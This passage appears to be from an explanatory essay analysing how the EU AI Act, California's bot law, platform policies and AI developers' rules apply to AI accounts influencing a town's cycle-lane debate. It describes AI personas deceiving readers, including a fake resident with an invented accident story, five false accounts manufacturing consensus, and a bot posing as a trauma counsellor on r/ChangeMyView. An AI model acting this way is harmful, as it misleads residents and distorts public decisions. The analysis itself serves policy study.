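A deployer must itself disclose that an AI generated a text if it publishes the text to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The European Commission includes local matters, and gives the example of an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision. An AI-generated post on an open forum about the cycle lane therefore requires disclosure, but the same post in a small, closed messaging group does not, because the Commission doesn't regard it as published. The rule also doesn't cover very short posts that convey no real knowledge, opinion or fact.

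No label is needed if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must at least check the facts; correcting the grammar isn't enough. The name and contact details of the responsible person or organisation should also be public. Helen's story could hardly meet these conditions, because anyone who checked it would find no nurse and no accident. A post listing five accurate points in favour of the lane could easily meet them if the group's secretary checked it. Residents could then read AI-written advocacy with no label, and might be able to find out who was responsible only from a website's terms and conditions, where the Commission allows the details to appear.

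Individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties as deployers. This exemption covers both a resident who uses a language model to put her objection into English and one who, on his own initiative, pastes in 50 AI-written arguments for the lane.

Another exclusion covers systems that researchers develop and use solely for scientific research. The Commission's example is a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. The Zurich team built its system only for its experiment, so Article 50 would probably not have stopped it. Data protection law and research ethics would still have applied.

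The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. An advertising agency with a turnover of €200,000 could therefore be fined at most €6,000 for running Helen, which might be less than its fee for the campaign. Anyone can complain to the national authority, so a shopkeeper who was suspicious of Helen would not have to show that Helen had harmed her.

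### What bystanders are owed

Most people who read a thread never reply to the AI in it. In the European Commission's reading, the provider owes notice to people who interact directly with a system, which doesn't include a resident who silently reads Helen's story. The rule on public-interest text does protect that resident, because it covers everyone exposed to the text. But that rule has exceptions for personal use and human review, so people who only read have less protection than people who reply to the AI.

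A permanent label beside a bot's account name would inform both the person it answers and anyone else reading the thread. If the bot identified itself only in its first reply, it might satisfy its duty to the person it answered, but someone who started reading halfway down the thread could miss the disclosure.

Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. These marks may help moderators and researchers, but ordinary readers cannot see them and would have to suspect a post before checking it.

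### The ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 applies to providers and deployers alike. The European Commission, in its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, breaks the ban on manipulation into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
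- The resulting behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban also requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. It applies even if nobody intended the manipulation, such as when a system picked up manipulative techniques in training.

Helen meets the first two conditions. She is a false identity with a false story, and the Commission's example of a deceptive technique is a chatbot that impersonates a friend or relative. The third condition is harder to establish. Experiments on persuasion usually report average shifts in opinion, which don't show that any particular resident decided differently because of Helen. An authority would need good evidence that the technique could change people's decisions, but not proof that it already had.

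The case would almost certainly fail the harm requirement. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and weighs how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Losing 40 parking spaces is a nuisance that the council can reverse. If a shop went bankrupt, its owner would have suffered serious financial harm, but someone would have to show that Helen's post led to the council's decision and that the decision led to the bankruptcy. The list does not include misleading a town about what its residents think. The Commission mentions broader harm to society only as something that can make the other kinds worse.

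The ban in Article 5 could apply if an AI account posing as a trauma counsellor, like the one on r/ChangeMyView, persuaded a reader with a history of abuse to give up treatment. The reader would not need to have interacted with the account, because the ban protects any person or group whose behaviour the system distorts, and it also counts harm to third parties. Article 5 therefore covers bystanders more fully than the provider's duty in Article 50, but only in cases far more harmful than the cycle lane example.

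Ordinary persuasion remains lawful. The Commission describes it as accurate, open about the system's objectives, and respectful of people's ability to decide for themselves, and says it can include appeals to emotion. An AI advocate that concealed its aim would not fit this description, but concealment without significant harm is not a breach. Labelling a system as AI does not guarantee that it is lawful, because people can know about an influence and still be unable to resist it.

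The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, and authorities have been able to impose it since August 2025. But about a year after the guidelines first appeared, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026) reported that no authority had announced any action under the bans. It is therefore still a matter of interpretation how strict the conditions are in practice.

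### Bot laws in the United States

Since July 2019, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* has made it unlawful to use a bot to interact with someone in California online if the user intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity and deceive them about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a commercial transaction or influence a vote in an election. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

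If the council decides on the cycle lane, there is no election, so the law does not apply to Helen. If the lane goes on a ballot, the law could apply to her, but probably not to an unlabelled bot that links to a genuine survey, because the bot deceives nobody about the content. The law also defines a bot narrowly, as an account where "all or substantially all" of the activity is not the result of a person (Akin Gump, *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots*, 2019). A campaign whose volunteers approved every AI draft could argue that its accounts were not bots. The law places no duty on the platforms.

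The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have required bots to identify themselves whatever their purpose, but it stalled in committee in August 2025. Newer state laws deal with other problems. New York and California now require notices from companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, and Maine requires them from chatbots used in trade that could mislead consumers. California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Ungovr, an online list of AI laws, and adds duties for large hosting platforms from January 2027. The act covers images, video and audio, but not written posts.

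### Reddit, X and Discord

Platforms can act without proving harm, and their rules are in some ways stricter than the law. X's *Developer Agreement* requires automated accounts to carry an "Automated" label and to state in their profiles that they are bots and who operates them. X's *Authenticity* (2025) requires accounts to be genuine and transparent about their "source, identity, and popularity". The popularity requirement is useful against version (d), because a synthetic consensus is false popularity even if every post is accurate.

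X has also limited when bots may reply. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that since February a bot can reply to a post only if the post's author has mentioned or quoted the bot's account. This gives authors some of the control they should have under the consent view, but it gives none to the other people in the thread. The rule also covers only automated replies, not those that someone types or pastes by hand.

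Reddit announced its current policy on 25 March 2026 under the headline "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", as PPC Land (2026) reports. The "[App]" label for permitted bots began appearing on profiles on 31 March, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). The label identifies an account as a bot but does not state the bot's aim. Individual forums can still set stricter rules, as r/ChangeMyView did.

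Reddit also checks that some accounts belong to humans. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that the checks are rare and that signs of automated posting trigger them. Users confirm they are human with Face ID or a passkey (a login credential stored on a device), and Reddit may restrict accounts that fail.

Discord, where people talk in group chats called servers, comes closest to asking the community first. A bot normally joins a server only if someone with permission to manage the server adds it, and it carries a visible tag. Discord forbids automating ordinary user accounts. But a manager can add a bot without the other members' consent, and most of them may learn of it only when it starts posting.

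The table shows how these rules apply to the four versions, assuming that software runs the accounts, the town is in the EU or California (whichever the row covers), and the discussion takes place on the platform named.

| Rule | (a) Helen | (b) Labelled advocate | (c) Labelled, all sides | (d) Five false residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | Breach | Label meets the text of the law; Commission also expects the group's name | Same as (b) | Breach |
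| AI Act, Article 5 | Deceptive, but significant harm is unlikely | No breach | No breach | Same as (a) |
| California bot law | Breach only if the lane is on a ballot | No breach | No breach | Same as (a) |
| X | Breach | Acceptable if it names its operator and replies only when invited | Same as (b) | Breach |
| Reddit | Breach | Acceptable with an [App] label, if the forum's rules allow it | Same as (b) | Breach |

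None of the rules distinguishes (b) from (c), although one AI has instructions to win the argument and the other to present all sides.

### What AI developers ask of their models

A developer's rules apply to an AI participant wherever it posts, as long as it runs on the developer's service. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the company's Claude models should behave. Operators may give Claude a different name and personality, but Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. It should also avoid influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses people's reason, and should help people think for themselves. By the constitution's test, something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

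OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, also permits personas. Under the spec, the model should not steer users towards an agenda of its own and should help them reach their own conclusions. It may produce political persuasion written for a general audience, but not persuasion that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group. A model that followed this rule would write the cycling group's leaflet but would refuse to search a parent's old posts for the argument most likely to persuade her.

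These principles work best when the person whose beliefs are at stake is talking to the model. Helen's readers would not be talking to Claude, so they couldn't ask it whether she was real. A member of the cycling group could ask Claude for a short first-person story about a nurse and a van, then post it as fact. Claude's honesty rules cover its own sincere statements, not stories that users request.

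The companies' usage policies deal with the operator instead. Both companies prohibit deceptive influence operations, but they disagree about open advocacy. OpenAI's October 2025 policy bars political campaigning and lobbying, which could exclude even the honest advocate in version (b). A month earlier, Anthropic narrowed its restrictions to political uses that are deceptive or disruptive, or that target voters. That seems the better rule for a town forum, since a small group that openly uses AI to make its case to the council isn't deceiving anyone.

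A developer can enforce such a policy by closing accounts, as Anthropic did with the networks it uncovered, but not against someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer. This is a practical option for a campaign, because Hackenburg and colleagues made a model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. Under EU law, Article 50 applies to open-source systems, but not to those who supply only a component, such as a model. The duty then falls on whoever turns the model into a bot, who may have the most to hide.

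### Proof of humanity and anonymity

If operators won't label their bots, platforms can ask people to show that they are human, but different checks establish different things. Face ID, for example, can confirm that a living person unlocked a phone, but not that the same person wrote the post. Someone can pass the check and still paste in AI text or hand the verified account over to a program.

It also doesn't establish that five accounts belong to five people, which requires a system that recognises when the same person comes back. Reddit is considering one called World ID, which scans people with a device called an orb and comes from a company run by Sam Altman. Such a system would make version (d) much harder to run, though the cycling group could still recruit four friends.

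Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, says the company wants to confirm that a human runs the account without learning who that person is. But local age-verification laws may require Reddit to use identity checks in the UK, Australia and some US states, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026). Reddit has good reason to prefer other methods. A woman describing an abusive husband may stop posting if she thinks anyone could trace the account to her, even if the platform promises that nobody can. A leak would also harm her more than it would harm the operator of a thousand fake accounts, who can buy new ones.

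Checking only suspicious accounts limits this burden, but people may look automated if they post quickly, use translation software or write in unusually regular prose. A forum that adopts such checks should therefore offer more than one way to pass and let users appeal to a person.

### Should the rules be stricter?

The best case for stricter rules starts with the fact that no law described here makes an AI advocate disclose its instructions. Residents facing version (b) can learn that the advocate is a machine, which many will have guessed, but the British experiment suggests that its instructions are the information people would act on. X already makes bots name their operators, so that is evidently feasible, and adding a line about the bot's aim would take a few seconds. The case for stricter rules on connected accounts is even clearer, because an honest campaign has little need for five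 accounts that appear to be unrelated.

One objection to disclosure rules is that they can violate free speech. In 1995 the US Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law against anonymous campaign literature, in a case about Margaret McIntyre's leaflets opposing a local school tax. A rule forcing everyone who used AI in a local argument to give their name would rightly face the same objection. It is less clear that the right to speak anonymously protects software posing as five neighbours, since McIntyre withheld her name but did not pretend to be several people.

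Stricter rules also mostly burden the people who obey them. A volunteer group worried about a fine may give up a useful tool, while a foreign operator with stolen accounts will ignore the law. The AI Act applies to providers abroad when people in the EU use their system's output, but an authority still has to find them. There can also be so many labels that nobody reads them, a problem the Commission acknowledges and calls "banner blindness". It is also easier for a group to misstate its aim than its name. The cycling group could truthfully describe its purpose as "informing residents about road safety" and still tell residents very little.

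These objections count against a broad duty on everyone who writes with AI, but have less force against a duty that depends on whether posting is automated and how many accounts are used. A resident who posts an AI-assisted comment under her own account could have no obligation. An organisation that lets software post for it would disclose its name, at least to the forum, and the side it had told the software to take. Anyone running several automated accounts in one discussion would have to link them publicly. Regulators could check these disclosures against the system's instructions, which is easier than proving that a post changed someone's mind and caused significant harm.
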